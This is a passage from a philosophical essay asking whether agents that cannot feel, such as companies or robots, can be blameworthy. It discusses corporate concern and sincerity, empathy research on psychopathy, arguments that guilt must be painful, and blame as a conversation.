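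Véliz also appeals to Hume's view of motivation. Semler agrees that action takes desires as well as beliefs, but adopts a theory that defines a desire "by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling". In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and she wants to write on it because she wants to share what she knows. These desires need not feel like anything. Thea may feel fulfilled after teaching her class, but that feeling would be an effect of getting what she wanted, so it can't be the desire itself.

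An unfeeling agent could apparently want other people to be well off in the same sense. Semler suggests it might even have more desires for other people's good than for its own, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying selfish desires.

Véliz argues that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull" of them. Semler replies that if a woman had made a long series of sensitive moral decisions, and we learned that feelings had played no part in them, we would not conclude that she had ignored the reasons for them. People also do the right thing when their feelings pull the other way.

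Another of Semler's replies is less convincing. Most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that people act only for their own benefit or, in one version, for their own pleasure. Semler argues that if people sometimes help others purely for the others' sake, moral motivation can't depend on feeling. But a feeling can move someone to act even when her goal isn't to change how she feels. A woman who sees a child fall into a pond may be moved by alarm, but she jumps in to save the child, not to get rid of the alarm. Véliz can therefore reject egoism and still hold that every unselfish act begins with a feeling.

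Véliz would then have to explain why only a feeling could begin one. The explanation seems to be that nothing matters to an agent that never feels, as Helm also held. Semler has shown that such an agent could pursue other people's good for its own sake. Helm and the functionalists disagree about whether this is enough for other people's good to matter to the agent, and examples about motivation do not settle that dispute.

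### Charity and Carey

Wanting to help people, even for its own sake, may not be enough. Grant Rozeboom, a philosopher who works on business ethics, illustrates this in *Corporate Moral Credit* with two women. Charity likes helping people in the way that others like baking bread or playing football. Carey gets no special enjoyment from helping, but she cares about the people she meets. Rozeboom thinks Carey deserves much more credit when each of them helps someone in need. The person Charity helped might be less grateful if he learned that he was just the nearest opportunity to help. Charity's motive will also lead her to help when she shouldn't, for example when a man would rather manage by himself.

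Charity is the one who enjoys helping, so Carey's credit doesn't come from a warm feeling about doing good. But Carey presumably has feelings of her own, such as worry when people are in trouble and relief when they are safe, and the example doesn't show that she would deserve as much credit without them.

Rozeboom's argument for that begins with Strawson's idea that people expect goodwill from one another. He proposes that goodwill matters because it involves "direct concern", meaning that other people count in an agent's deliberation whether or not they serve the agent's other purposes. He then describes two attitudes of goodwill by the part they play in deliberation. If I respect you, I treat your decisions about your own affairs as a reason not to interfere, and I set aside many of the reasons I might have to interfere. I also keep track of how my plans affect those decisions and give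 you a say beforehand. If I care about you, I understand what it is like for you to live with the results of my actions, watch for anything in those results that would make you worse off, and want to remove it for that reason alone.

An agent that did all this would be directly concerned for you even if it felt nothing. Rozeboom accepts that we are especially grateful to people whose feelings show their concern. He thinks this is because, in most human beings, feelings are an important sign that the other parts of concern are present.

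A company could have direct concern through its rules for making decisions. Rozeboom imagines a company whose managers write policies that affect its contractors' personal lives, such as rules about social media posts. The company requires the managers to ask for the contractors' views and to leave the contractors room to decide for themselves, unless a very important aim can't be met in any other way. The managers may ignore the contractors' views only for very strong reasons of comparable moral importance.

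To illustrate care, he imagines a dairy company developing a new cheese. The company investigates whether people can eat the usual amount as part of a healthy diet, whether the packaging encourages them to eat too much, and whether waste from its suppliers' farms harms anyone. Staff must also not seriously consider any plan that would significantly harm the people whose welfare the company monitors, unless the plan is necessary to prevent comparable harm to another such group. They are supposed to reject such a plan without weighing the harm against the profit, however large the profit might be.

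Having such rules is not enough for a company to deserve credit. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges honest prices because it is good for business. Such a shopkeeper might also be fond of his customers without acting on that fondness. Rozeboom similarly asks which of a company's procedures led to a decision and which ensured that the staff carried it out. The company deserves credit only if its procedures for respect or care played one of these roles.

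The account may be weakest where it requires an agent to understand what it is like for someone to live with the results. Rozeboom instead requires a company to gather information about people's welfare and pass it to whoever makes the decision. If feeling is only a source of moral knowledge, this substitute may work. If Véliz is right that an agent needs some experience of suffering to understand it, the company could still meet the conditions for respect, but not all of those for care.

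Nobody in the company has to share its concern for contractors. An employee might follow the rule about them to earn a bonus, and the executives might have adopted it because it saves money on staff turnover. One objection is that the company's concern is then an accident, since it would disappear if the bonuses changed. Rozeboom replies that a company's procedures are its motives, so changing the procedures would change the motives, and credit for an action doesn't depend on whether one might have had different motives. That seems right about a single action, because a bad-tempered man deserves credit for one real act of kindness. It is less satisfying as an account of caring, which is a lasting concern. If a policy is unlikely to survive the next change of management, we would hesitate to say that the company cares about its contractors. That is a reason to want a more durable policy, but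 it doesn't show that caring must be felt, since people's feelings can be short-lived too.

Rozeboom thinks his account avoids a gap in Björnsson and Hess's. They identify functions of guilt and indignation that a company can have, but he thinks they don't explain why those functions should be enough for blame. He derives his functions from what people respond to when they are grateful or resentful, which is whether they count in another agent's deliberation. His paper is about credit, but a similar argument could be made about blame. If a company can give people direct weight in its decisions and doesn't, then unlike a falling branch, it has failed to show them regard it could have shown. A critic can still object that people are also grateful for warmth, and that Rozeboom has picked out only the part of goodwill a company can have.

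### Concern and image

Rozeboom's account also distinguishes concern from public relations. Suppose several factories once dumped waste into a river, and a campaigner asks the companies to share the cost of dredging it. Only Papyrus, a paper manufacturer, agrees, and it pays for everything, even when the work costs more than expected. If the procedures behind this decision were aimed only at improving Papyrus's local reputation so that it could recruit better staff, Rozeboom thinks the campaigner could be somewhat grateful but should be cautious about relying on the company in future. If they were aimed at the health of people living near the river, he thinks the campaigner would have good reason to trust it.

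Rozeboom (2025) turns this into a definition in *Corporate Sincerity*. A company is sincere when it means others to understand its words or actions as expressing certain values, and those values guide its words or actions in practice. A company that issues a statement about justice because its marketing department expects customers to like it meets only the first condition.

Two American disputes show what evidence people use to judge whether a company is sincere. The retailer Hobby Lobby asked for a religious exemption from subsidising certain contraceptives for its employees. Supporters pointed out that it had long closed its shops on Sundays and given widely to religious charities. Critics pointed to its involvement in smuggling historical artefacts from Iraq, which is hard to reconcile with the biblical rule against theft. Starbucks publicly supports gay and transgender rights every June.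 It has lobbied the Senate for a law protecting same-sex marriage, but it also sells expensive themed drinks, and critics have accused it of neglecting the needs of its part-time gay and transgender employees.

All of this evidence concerns whether the company's conduct fits the values it professes, including when those values are costly or few customers are watching, and not whether anyone at the company, or the company itself, felt anything. Amy Sepinwall worries that an account like Rozeboom's leaves too much room for insincerity, since a company might only act as if it cared. Rozeboom answers that a company with the full set of functions is sincere enough. This is plausible if those functions include ones that operate in private. An actor playing a loving father stops when the play ends, and if he went on looking after the child for twenty years, it would be odd to insist that he was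 still acting.

### Psychopathy as evidence

Philosophers who think that accountability requires feeling often appeal to people who seem to lack the relevant feelings, because companies and robots are disputed cases. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsive behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which an assessor scores from an interview and the person's records. According to Medical News Today, around 1 per cent of the general population and 23 per cent of prisoners have psychopathy.

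Psychopaths seem to be real-life examples of Jack. They are often intelligent and can tell you what other people consider wrong, but it doesn't appear to trouble them. Shoemaker thinks regard for others depends on empathy, and in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) he makes the capacity for regard a condition of accountability. On his view, anger that demands regard doesn't fit someone incapable of giving it.

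Véliz also cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Psychopaths can feel some things, so Véliz claims only that the ability to feel pleasure and pain is necessary for moral agency, and adds that moral emotions may be necessary too. Véliz suggests that psychopaths may be callous partly because they are less sensitive to pain themselves. Reduced sensitivity to pain can't be the whole explanation, because the people Danziger studied had never felt physical pain and scored much like anyone else on emotional empathy.

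Semler mentions two other explanations of what is wrong with psychopaths. One is Paul Litton's view that they have wide-ranging problems governing themselves rationally, which could make them less responsive to reasons of every kind. The other, drawn from Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, is that they understand morality well enough but choose not to act on it or lack the motivation. They might then simply be bad moral agents who are open to blame. Russell replies to accounts like Litton's that the missing moral sense is the main reason psychopaths respond so poorly to moral considerations. The explanations overlap on much of how psychopaths behave but differ on its cause and on whether it excuses them.

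### What the studies measure

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, sharing the feeling. According to a common theory, psychopaths have normal cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate people without caring about them. Some results fit this theory. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners' ability to judge emotions from photographs of eyes was almost unrelated to their psychopathy scores, with a correlation of 0.087 that could easily be due to chance.

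Campos, Pasion and colleagues, in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 sets of results covering 142,692 people. The table shows how many standard deviations below the comparison groups two kinds of sample scored.

| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Samples higher in psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial groups | −0.43 | −0.11 |

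A difference of 0.40 is real but moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more psychopathic samples has more affective empathy than about a third of the comparison group, which is far from having none. The second row also fits poorly with the view that sharing others' feelings is the main thing that keeps people from harming them, since the antisocial groups had more trouble understanding feelings than sharing them.

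Even the moderate deficit is in dispute. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist and, according to *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, found no consistent or replicable evidence that these people lack empathy. The two reviews need not contradict each other, because a sample can be "higher in psychopathy" without containing many people who would count as psychopaths. Researchers also define "empathy" in many ways, and one review counted 43 definitions. But if Larsen and colleagues are right, the psychopath without empathy, on whom philosophers have relied, may be rare even among diagnosed psychopaths.

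The best-known experiment suggests that psychopaths may be able to empathise but seldom do it unprompted. Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. All of them watched short films in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. At first, according to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, the researchers told participants to watch as they would a favourite film. Later, the researchers told them to feel with the people in the films. Participants also experienced similar touches themselves, so that the researchers could find which brain regions were involved in feeling them first-hand.

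When participants simply watched the films, these regions responded less strongly in the offenders than in the others. When the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the films, the difference became much smaller. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, compared the offenders' empathy to a switch, and The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* quotes him as saying that "by default, it seems to be off".

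*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* also points out that most earlier studies recorded people's reactions while they passively looked at pictures or listened to noises. A weak reaction under those conditions doesn't show that psychopaths are unable to respond normally, because they may be paying attention to something else or have little motivation to respond.

A larger study points the other way. Researchers scanned 121 inmates of an American prison while showing them pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and asked them to imagine the accident happening to themselves or to someone else. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) reports that inmates with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, two areas involved in emotion, when they imagined another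 person in pain. So being asked to empathise may not always be enough.

Brain activity is also an uncertain guide to what anyone feels. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* accepts that Meffert's results suggest an ability that psychopaths don't use spontaneously, but calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural. Brain research on psychopathy has also often produced weak results. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of one region at the front of the brain and found that most of the relationships examined were null.

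If Meffert and colleagues are right, it is harder to excuse psychopaths on the ground that they cannot empathise. A husband who remembers his wife's birthday only when reminded is able to remember it, and she can blame him for not trying harder. But the husband at least sees why he should. A psychopath may never see any reason to empathise, and an ability he uses only when a researcher tells him to may not be the one Shoemaker has in mind.

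### Separating the feeling from the function

None of this research separates a loss of feeling from a loss of function. To do that, researchers would have to find people who feel nothing for others but are still reliably and directly moved by their needs. Psychopaths are the wrong people to study, because other people's needs seldom move them. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* describes an old puzzle, the "emotion paradox", in which psychopaths appear to understand emotional information but fail to use it to guide what they do. That is already a failure of function. On Björnsson and Hess's account, a psychopath who could never be directly moved by another person's distress would lack the second capacity, so they could exempt him from full accountability without mentioning how anything feels.

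Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and make moral judgements, so empathy can't be necessary for moral agency. Elisa Aaltola replied that their difficulty is mainly with cognitive empathy, and that they often share other people's feelings strongly. If so, they are not examples of moral agents without feeling. Aaltola concluded that affective empathy is the kind of empathy moral agency requires. Semler answers that comparing autistic people with psychopaths cannot establish this, since the two groups differ in other ways too, including how well they govern themselves.

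Some psychopathic offenders may partly make up for their lack of feeling for others by using cognitive strategies on moral tasks, according to earlier findings mentioned in *Rational, emotional, or both?* Suppose a man like this knows that he feels nothing when other people are distressed. He makes it a rule to ask how his plans will affect them, and over the years this becomes a habit. When he realises that moving abroad would leave his elderly neighbour with nobody to drive her to hospital, he arranges for someone else to do it before he goes, though he expects no thanks and takes no pleasure in helping.

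He may have begun only to stay out of prison, but if he would still make the arrangement even if nobody would ever know he had skipped it, his neighbour counts in his deliberation for her own sake. It is then hard to see why he should be excused if he one day forgets her. She could reasonably be angry with him. She might also expect him to feel bad about it, which he may be unable to do.

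## Whether guilt must hurt

Suppose the man who makes it a rule to consider other people's needs does forget his neighbour, and she misses her hospital appointment. When he finds out, he tells her it was his fault, gets her another appointment, drives her there, and keeps her dates in his diary from then on. He has admitted the fault, made amends and changed, which is most of what guilt leads people to do. He also seems to meet Björnsson and Hess's third condition on caring, the disposition to correct oneself after failing. But he has felt no pain over forgetting her. Several philosophers think that guilt necessarily hurts, and that anyone who is to blame deserves that pain.

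### Self-correction without suffering

Pain might help people correct themselves in two ways. It could work like a fine, so that a man keeps his promises to avoid feeling bad again, or like an alarm that draws his attention to what he did. Björnsson (2022), in *Blame, deserved guilt, and harms to standing*, thinks ordinary self-blame is more like an alarm. His example is Judy, an expert juggler who miscalculates a throw and ruins a sequence with a chainsaw and two torches. She is annoyed because she fell short of her own standard, and she tries again and succeeds. Björnsson doesn't think her annoyance amounts to even mild suffering, or that she deserves it. If she could reduce the annoyance to almost nothing by meditating, and still learn from the mistake, she would have no reason not to.

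Björnsson's explanation is that an unpleasant feeling isn't suffering if the person is at peace with it, as people usually are with the pain of a sports massage. So Judy can correct herself without suffering. She does feel something, but the feeling serves to draw her attention to the fault and prompt her to improve. Another agent might have some other way to do this, just as June had a silent alarm in place of fear.

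Judy has let nobody down, though. When someone has wronged another person, it seems right that recognising it should hurt.

### The argument from deserved guilt

In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, Carlsson (2017) holds that to be blameworthy just is to deserve to feel guilty. In *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, McKenna (2019) explains that this kind of desert justifies blaming a person just because of how she acted, regardless of any good the blame does. Carlsson also holds that guilt is painful by definition, so a person who believes he acted badly but isn't pained by the thought isn't feeling guilt.

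Carlsson reaches this view by rejecting two others. The first, defended by Peter Graham, is that a person is blameworthy if resentment would be an accurate response to him. Graham imagines that Sam is being tortured when Adam walks past the window. Adam has no way to help him, but a smile of delight spreads across Adam's face. Graham thinks Sam is right to resent Adam, even if Adam can no more control the smile than he could a blush. Carlsson objects that people express resentment by scolding and reproaching, which can hurt, and that an emotion's accuracy doesn't give anyone permission to hurt people. Phineas Gage, for example, became antisocial after an iron rod went through the front of his brain. If he made a cruel joke about Mary, she could truthfully say that he had shown ill will, but he might reasonably complain if she berated him for it.

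The second view is that a blameworthy person deserves to have others express their resentment to him. Carlsson imagines John and Paul, who commit equally serious crimes and have no excuse. Both are scolded, which leaves John badly shaken but doesn't bother Paul. Although they received the same treatment, Paul doesn't seem to have got what he deserves. Carlsson concludes that wrongdoers deserve the harm rather than the scolding, and in particular the pain of recognising what they have done. This implies that John and Paul deserve the same amount of pain if they deserve equal guilt.

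Randolph Clarke defends a similar view. In *Some Theses on Desert* (2013), Clarke treats guilt as the main example of a specific kind of suffering that wrongdoers might deserve, and contrasts this modest idea with the claim that some people deserve eternal torment. In *Moral Responsibility, Guilt, and Retributivism* (2016), Clarke argues that a blameworthy person deserves to feel guilty, to the right extent and at the right time, because she is culpable. Carlsson reverses this explanation, arguing that she is blameworthy because she deserves to feel guilty, but on both views everyone who is blameworthy deserves to feel guilty.

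Carlsson's aim was to explain why people are to blame only for what they can control. But his view also suggests an argument against holding unfeeling agents accountable:

1. Every blameworthy agent deserves to feel guilty.
2. Guilt is painful by nature.
3. An agent cannot deserve a feeling that it could never have.
4. So an agent that could never feel pain is never blameworthy.

If this argument is right, Acme was not to blame even if it did poison the river, and no apology or clean-up could change that. Björnsson and Hess can't answer it by finding something else that does what pain does, because the argument doesn't depend on what pain does.

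The third premise is plausible. A woman born without a sense of smell can deserve a bunch of roses as much as anyone, but it would be odd to say that she deserves to smell them. But some blameworthy people can no longer feel anything. Clarke, in *Desert of Blame* (2024), is confident that the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot is still blameworthy, but doubts that he still deserves a harmful response from anyone, since he is dead. Pol Pot could once have felt guilty, so his case doesn't show that an agent that could never feel guilty might be blameworthy, but it does suggest that being blameworthy is different from deserving to be hurt.

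The same goes for living people who have felt guilty enough. Clarke argues in *Still Guilty* that anyone who is blameworthy for something remains so forever. In Florida State University's *FSU philosopher analyzes guilt, blame in latest research*, he grants that a person can suffer all the guilt she deserves for an offence. If she is still blameworthy afterwards, her blameworthiness can't consist in deserving more guilt. Fazeli, in a dissertation on how blameworthiness changes over time, argues instead that blameworthiness can end when wrongdoers receive the harm they deserve, and that it otherwise outlasts their deaths. Carlsson (2024) notes in *Debt and Desert* that if people deserve to suffer, they deserve to suffer a certain amount.

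The case for the first premise is weaker than it looks. Carlsson's point about Gage is that we need a good reason to express blame because it can hurt. A dentist also needs a good reason to cause pain, but that doesn't mean a filling has to be painful. Similarly, Carlsson's point gives us a reason to be careful about blaming creatures who feel pain, but no reason to excuse an agent that we can't hurt.

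The comparison between John and Paul is more relevant, because it concerns what wrongdoers deserve and not only what others may do to them. But Paul differs from John both in feeling no pain and in not taking his crime seriously. Suppose a third man, Peter, commits the same crime and isn't pained by it either, but he turns himself in, sells his car to repay the victim, and spends his weekends for a year repairing the damage. It is much less clear that Peter is getting away with something. If Paul's case bothers us mainly because he doesn't care what he did, it doesn't show that wrongdoers deserve pain.

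### What the victim is owed

Portmore's *Deserving to Suffer* gives a separate argument, that wrongdoers deserve guilt because they owe it to the people they have wronged. He thinks they owe it to their victims to hold themselves accountable, to show the regard they previously failed to show, and to appreciate fully what they did. It would be unfair, he says, if only the victims fully appreciated it.

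Portmore thinks that full appreciation takes more than belief. A woman might believe on good authority that another passenger in her subway carriage is dangerous, but she doesn't fully appreciate the danger until she is afraid. Her attention then fixes on his suspicious behaviour, she forgets that she is thirsty, and her body gets ready to fight or run. Guilt similarly turns a wrongdoer's thoughts to the victim and to what he should have done, and makes him want to confess and make amends. An agent without experience could undergo most of these effects. Portmore will say that the painful feeling is also part of appreciating the wrong, but his examples don't show how much appreciation would be lost if only that feeling were missing.

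Portmore also compares two drivers, Blane and Inocencia, who each kill a pedestrian when their brakes fail. Blane knew his brakes needed fixing but was too lazy to do it, while Inocencia's had a flaw that nobody could have detected. If only one of them is going to feel guilty, it seems more just for it to be Blane. Portmore takes this to support the claim that the blameworthy deserve guilt, but he emphasises that the claim is modest. It doesn't even imply that Blane's guilt would be a good thing overall, since it also adds to the suffering in the world.

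Nelkin (2019) separates the claim that wrongdoers deserve guilt from the claims that their guilt is good in itself and that other people have a reason to bring it about. Portmore describes an example of hers in which you can make someone feel guilty just by looking at him. He has already reformed, and his guilt would do nothing for his relationship with the person he wronged. Nelkin doesn't think you would be making a mistake if you decided not to give him the look.

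Nelkin's example of the two drivers can't settle whether an unfeeling agent could be blameworthy. Both drivers can feel guilty, and comparing them shows which one should bear the pain if one of them has to. If nobody felt any pain, one driver would still be blameworthy and the other innocent.

Portmore's appeal to what victims are owed is more troublesome. The women whose doctor refused them pain relief might want her to feel the weight of what she put them through, and Portmore gives grounds for thinking they are entitled to that. An unfeeling agent could never provide it. But someone who borrows more than he could ever repay still owes the money. Likewise, if victims are entitled to have the wrongdoer painfully appreciate the wrong, an unfeeling agent might be to blame even though it can't make full amends. That would count against its being fully accountable, but it wouldn't justify excusing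 the agent from everything else it owed.

### Punishment

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon couldn't be held responsible for a war crime it committed, because to hold someone responsible we must be able to punish them, and we can't punish a machine that can't suffer. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) begins with people's desire, when they are harmed, to find someone who deserves to suffer for it. Danaher argued that as robots cause more harm, this desire will often have no suitable target, because the robot won't be one and the people who made it may not have done anything culpable.

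A retribution gap could cause serious trouble for courts and victims. But the gap exists only if robots are unsuitable targets of retribution, so it can't be the reason for thinking they are unsuitable.

Sparrow gives a reason, but both steps of the argument are open to question. A woman who breaks a friend's confidence is to blame, even if nobody has a right to punish her. Clarke also separates blame from punishment. On his view, feeling guilty is not a way of inflicting suffering on oneself, and deserving to feel guilty doesn't justify punishment. Björnsson and Hess mention in a note that a philosopher might require the capacity for guilt only in those we punish, not in everyone we blame.

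Punishment may not require suffering. Courts punish companies by fining them or barring them from public contracts, which deprives them of things they are organised to get. If a billionaire pays a fine without noticing, we may think the punishment was too light, but it was still a punishment. It seems too light because it takes too little from the offender, and a court can certainly take a lot from a company.

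### A company gives up a profitable practice

Björnsson and Hess consider the demand for pain as it arises in indignation. Indignation is partly retributive, so an angry person may feel that the wrongdoer hasn't properly taken in her anger unless he is pained by what he did, even if he admits his fault, compensates her and is willing to change. Their first reply is that accountability doesn't depend on meeting this demand. An agent that can recognise moral facts and be moved by them is a fitting target of indignation, whether or not it can be pained. This position is consistent, but someone who shares Carlsson's intuitions about Paul will want to know why the demand doesn't matter.

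The second reply offers the angry person something in place of pain. Björnsson and Hess suggest that pain appeals to her because it disrupts the wrongdoer and because he wants to avoid it. A guilty organisation also undergoes a disruption it wants to avoid, because the values it is trying to adopt conflict with habits and commitments built on its old ones.

A hypothetical chain of electrical shops makes a fifth of its profit from extended warranties. Its internal reviewers find that manufacturers' guarantees already covered most of the customers who bought a warranty, and that the company wrote its sales script to stop them from noticing. The board concludes that the company cheated its customers because it cared too little about them, and it stops selling the warranties that day.

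The sales staff earn half their bonuses from warranties, and the company has promised them those bonuses. It has also borrowed money to open twelve more shops, assuming the warranty income would continue. Its most experienced managers rose by selling warranties, and they want to phase them out slowly. Customer service wants to refund everyone, but finance wants to refund only the people who complain. While they argue, nobody orders the Christmas stock. The company is committed to keeping its promises and running smoothly, so it has good reason to want these problems to end.

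In some ways this is like guilt. The company is in conflict because it recognises that it did wrong, and the conflict is hard to resolve because warranties used to matter more to it than customers did. It could end the conflict dishonestly by deciding that the warranties weren't so bad, as people sometimes talk themselves out of guilt. If it had stopped selling warranties only because a new law banned them, it would have had the same trouble with the bonuses and the loan, but it wouldn't have been trying to change what it valued.

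But unlike guilt, the disruption depends more on how deeply a practice is embedded in the business than on how wrong it was. Another chain that used the same script but had more flexible contracts could put everything right in a weekend. A company that once covered up a customer's death could perhaps admit it without changing anything about how it now works. So companies that are equally to blame could be disrupted to very different degrees, which is what Carlsson found unsatisfactory about scolding John and Paul. Björnsson and Hess could reply that people who are equally to blame also differ in how guilty they feel. But Carlsson can say that those people still deserve the same guilt, and that feeling more guilt always means being in more pain, whereas a company can be guiltier than another without being more disrupted.

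The shops' disruption isn't suffering in the usual sense. Björnsson suggests in a later paper that an unpleasant feeling becomes suffering when the person who has it wants it to stop. The company wants its conflict to stop, but the conflict isn't a feeling of any kind.

The disruption could still be a substitute for suffering, depending on what angry customers want. They might want the company to lose something that matters to it. David Brink and Dana Nelkin, whose view Clarke discusses in *Desert of Blame*, hold that a wrongdoer deserves some setback to her interests, though she need not feel it. On that view the disruption would be enough, and the cost of the refunds might be too. (Clarke doesn't think that what people deserve always has to affect their interests. A student can deserve a C whether it helps her, harms her or makes no difference.) But if the customers want the company to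 feel pain at the thought of what it did to them, the disruption is no substitute.

Björnsson and Hess write that, as far as they can see, the disruption can satisfy the retributive side of indignation as well as pain can. That seems too optimistic. A customer might be pleased to hear that the shops had a terrible autumn, but probably because she is picturing miserable managers. The disruption is more convincing as evidence of the company's priorities. If the company puts up with months of chaos to treat its customers properly, those customers have good reason to think it now takes them seriously.

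### Blame that does not aim at suffering

Many accounts of blame don't include the idea that the wrongdoer should suffer. Carlsson mentions Nomy Arpaly's view that blaming someone is judging the quality of her will, and T. M. Scanlon's view that it is changing one's relationship with her. Clarke describes someone who, without being angry, stops thinking warmly of a friend because of something the friend did, no longer enjoys her successes, and avoids her company. He is inclined to count this as blame, and thinks the friend could deserve it. An agent that can't suffer could presumably deserve it too.

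Carlsson accepts that such accounts capture something important, but he is concerned with the kind of blame that sceptics about free will reject. A sceptic can agree that a lie damages a friendship. Accountability also involves anger, so showing that we can blame an unfeeling agent by withdrawing from it isn't enough to show that the agent is accountable.

Björnsson's 2022 paper is more helpful here because it also covers angry blame. In its main example, Jiro has promised to visit his friend Joan, who is going through a crisis, but his writing is going well and he knowingly stays at home. When he sees that Joan is calling, he is horrified at what he has done. He has treated other people like this before and has grown unhappy with himself for it, and he now changes his priorities completely. He apologises and hurries over, determined to do right by her and relieved to have given up his old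 values. Björnsson thinks that Jiro is to blame and deserves blame, but that he need not suffer at any point and doesn't deserve to suffer in addition to responding as he does.

Gideon Rosen argued that a wrongdoer who cheerfully promises to do better, without any guilt, leaves resentment partly unsatisfied. Björnsson agrees that something is wrong with the cheerful wrongdoer, but points out that people can be serious without suffering. Someone who listens carefully while a friend describes how he hurt her is not cheerful, but he need not be suffering.

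Björnsson still has to explain why people so often think wrongdoers deserve to feel bad. His explanation begins with standing, his term for the weight that someone's interests and point of view receive in thought and action. When Jiro stayed at home, he gave Joan's needs too little weight compared with his own. If he merely gives them the right weight from now on, he will still have favoured himself overall. To correct the imbalance, he has to put her first for a while. Nobody else can do that for him, because even if other people helped Joan and snubbed Jiro, he would still have put himself ahead of her.

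On Björnsson's account, wrongdoers deserve to have their own interests take second place, which often hurts but doesn't have to. Jiro could put Joan first by ignoring his interest in avoiding pain and facing what he did, however much it hurt. But he could also do it by dropping his work and spending the evening with her.

This differs from the position in the 2017 paper, in which he and Hess offered disruption as a substitute for pain. Björnsson now denies that the blameworthy necessarily deserve to suffer. He still thinks that guilt tends to hurt partly because of inner conflict, as people resist giving up things they care about. That conflict closely resembles the one in the shops. But Jiro changes so quickly that he seems to have little resistance to overcome, and Björnsson doesn't think Jiro gets off lightly. The later paper therefore supports the first of the 2017 replies and makes the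 second largely unnecessary.

It also better explains what the shops should do. If they only stop selling the warranties, they will still have favoured themselves at their customers' expense. They should refund everyone, including people who never noticed, and delay opening the new shops if necessary. How much they owe depends on how badly they treated their customers, not on how difficult it is to reorganise the business.

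But Jiro is a person, and he feels horror, regret and concern for Joan. The example shows at most that he doesn't have to suffer, not that he could do without these feelings. A critic could accept that guilt needn't be painful and still insist that a wrongdoer has to feel something. Björnsson's account of standing gives the critic little support, because an agent could put Joan's interests ahead of its own without feeling anything. The critic would have to say that Jiro's horror is itself part of what he owes Joan.

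Björnsson suggests that resentment is an angry sense of having been given too little weight, and that it motivates people to correct the imbalance. If so, the shops could give their angry customers what they are asking for. Carlsson would answer that the customers are also asking for guilt, which even a generous refund doesn't provide.

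## Receiving anger and being forgiven

A customer who only wants her money back from a chain of electrical shops could fill in a form. If she writes a furious letter instead, she probably also wants someone to understand how the company treated her and to answer for it. Accountability is partly an exchange in which one party expresses anger and the other takes it in and replies. A company that feels nothing might correct its faults and refund every customer but still be unable to take part in that exchange.

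### Blame as a conversation

Philosophers of language distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker means by saying it. In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), McKenna argued that actions have a similar kind of meaning, which depends on the quality of the agent's will. In his example, Leslie makes a remark about Hispanics that strikes Daphne as racist. The two friends normally have lunch together, but this time Daphne is meeting a Hispanic friend of theirs and doesn't invite Leslie.

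In McKenna's view, Leslie's remark opens a conversation. Daphne replies by not inviting Leslie, which means something only because an invitation would have been normal. Leslie can then account for the remark, perhaps by apologising, explaining that Daphne misheard, or defiantly standing by it. Any punishment comes later, in response to both the remark and Leslie's account of it.

If I have no idea how you will take my words, I don't fully know what I am telling you. In *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, a review of McKenna's book, Russell (2017) explains that McKenna thinks the same is true of action. An agent that couldn't interpret resentment wouldn't appreciate the significance of what it does to people. It would also miss what Stephen Darwall calls second-personal reasons, which exist because someone entitled to make a demand has made it. McKenna concludes that a fully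 responsible agent must be able to hold itself and others responsible, and that this requires being susceptible to emotions like resentment.

McKenna had already applied these ideas to companies in *Collective responsibility and an agent meaning theory* (2006). As Shoemaker reports the argument, McKenna doubts that companies are persons, because a person can reflect on her desires and care which of them move her. But being a person wouldn't be enough for responsibility, since some people with serious mental illnesses aren't responsible. A responsible agent also needs emotional abilities that let it grasp a wide range of moral reasons, and McKenna is extremely sceptical that companies have them. He accepts that companies can do immoral things and that others can make them pay for the damage.

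The comparison with conversation makes it plausible that an accountable agent must understand anger, but gives less support to the idea that it must be able to feel anger. To understand the customer's letter, the shops would have to recognise that she is accusing them of treating her as easy money, that a gift voucher would insult her, and that blaming a computer error would be a lie. If they could do that, and could write a similar letter to a supplier that had cheated them, they would seem to have both halves of the competence.

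Much of McKenna's account of how blame hurts also fits companies. He says that blame disrupts a person's normal dealings with others, interferes with her freedom to live as she likes, and threatens her emotional stability. A boycott can disrupt a company's dealings with its customers, and a demand for explanations can keep its board from getting on with its plans. Only the threat to emotional stability requires a mind that can be upset, and McKenna denies that blame has to aim at harm.

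Russell raises a different problem, which is that resentment can be entirely justified even when expressing it wouldn't move the conversation forward. If so, a company's inability to join the conversation might show that talking to it is pointless, without showing that anyone is wrong to resent it.

### Where to direct anger at BP

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. The damaged well released nearly five million barrels of oil. Shoemaker was living in New Orleans, where people were furious, especially as they learned how negligent BP had been. Many protested at BP petrol stations and boycotted them. But BP had sold its stations years earlier, so the boycott mostly hurt the small businesses that owned them. The anger had no clear target, and Shoemaker recalls that it soon faded.

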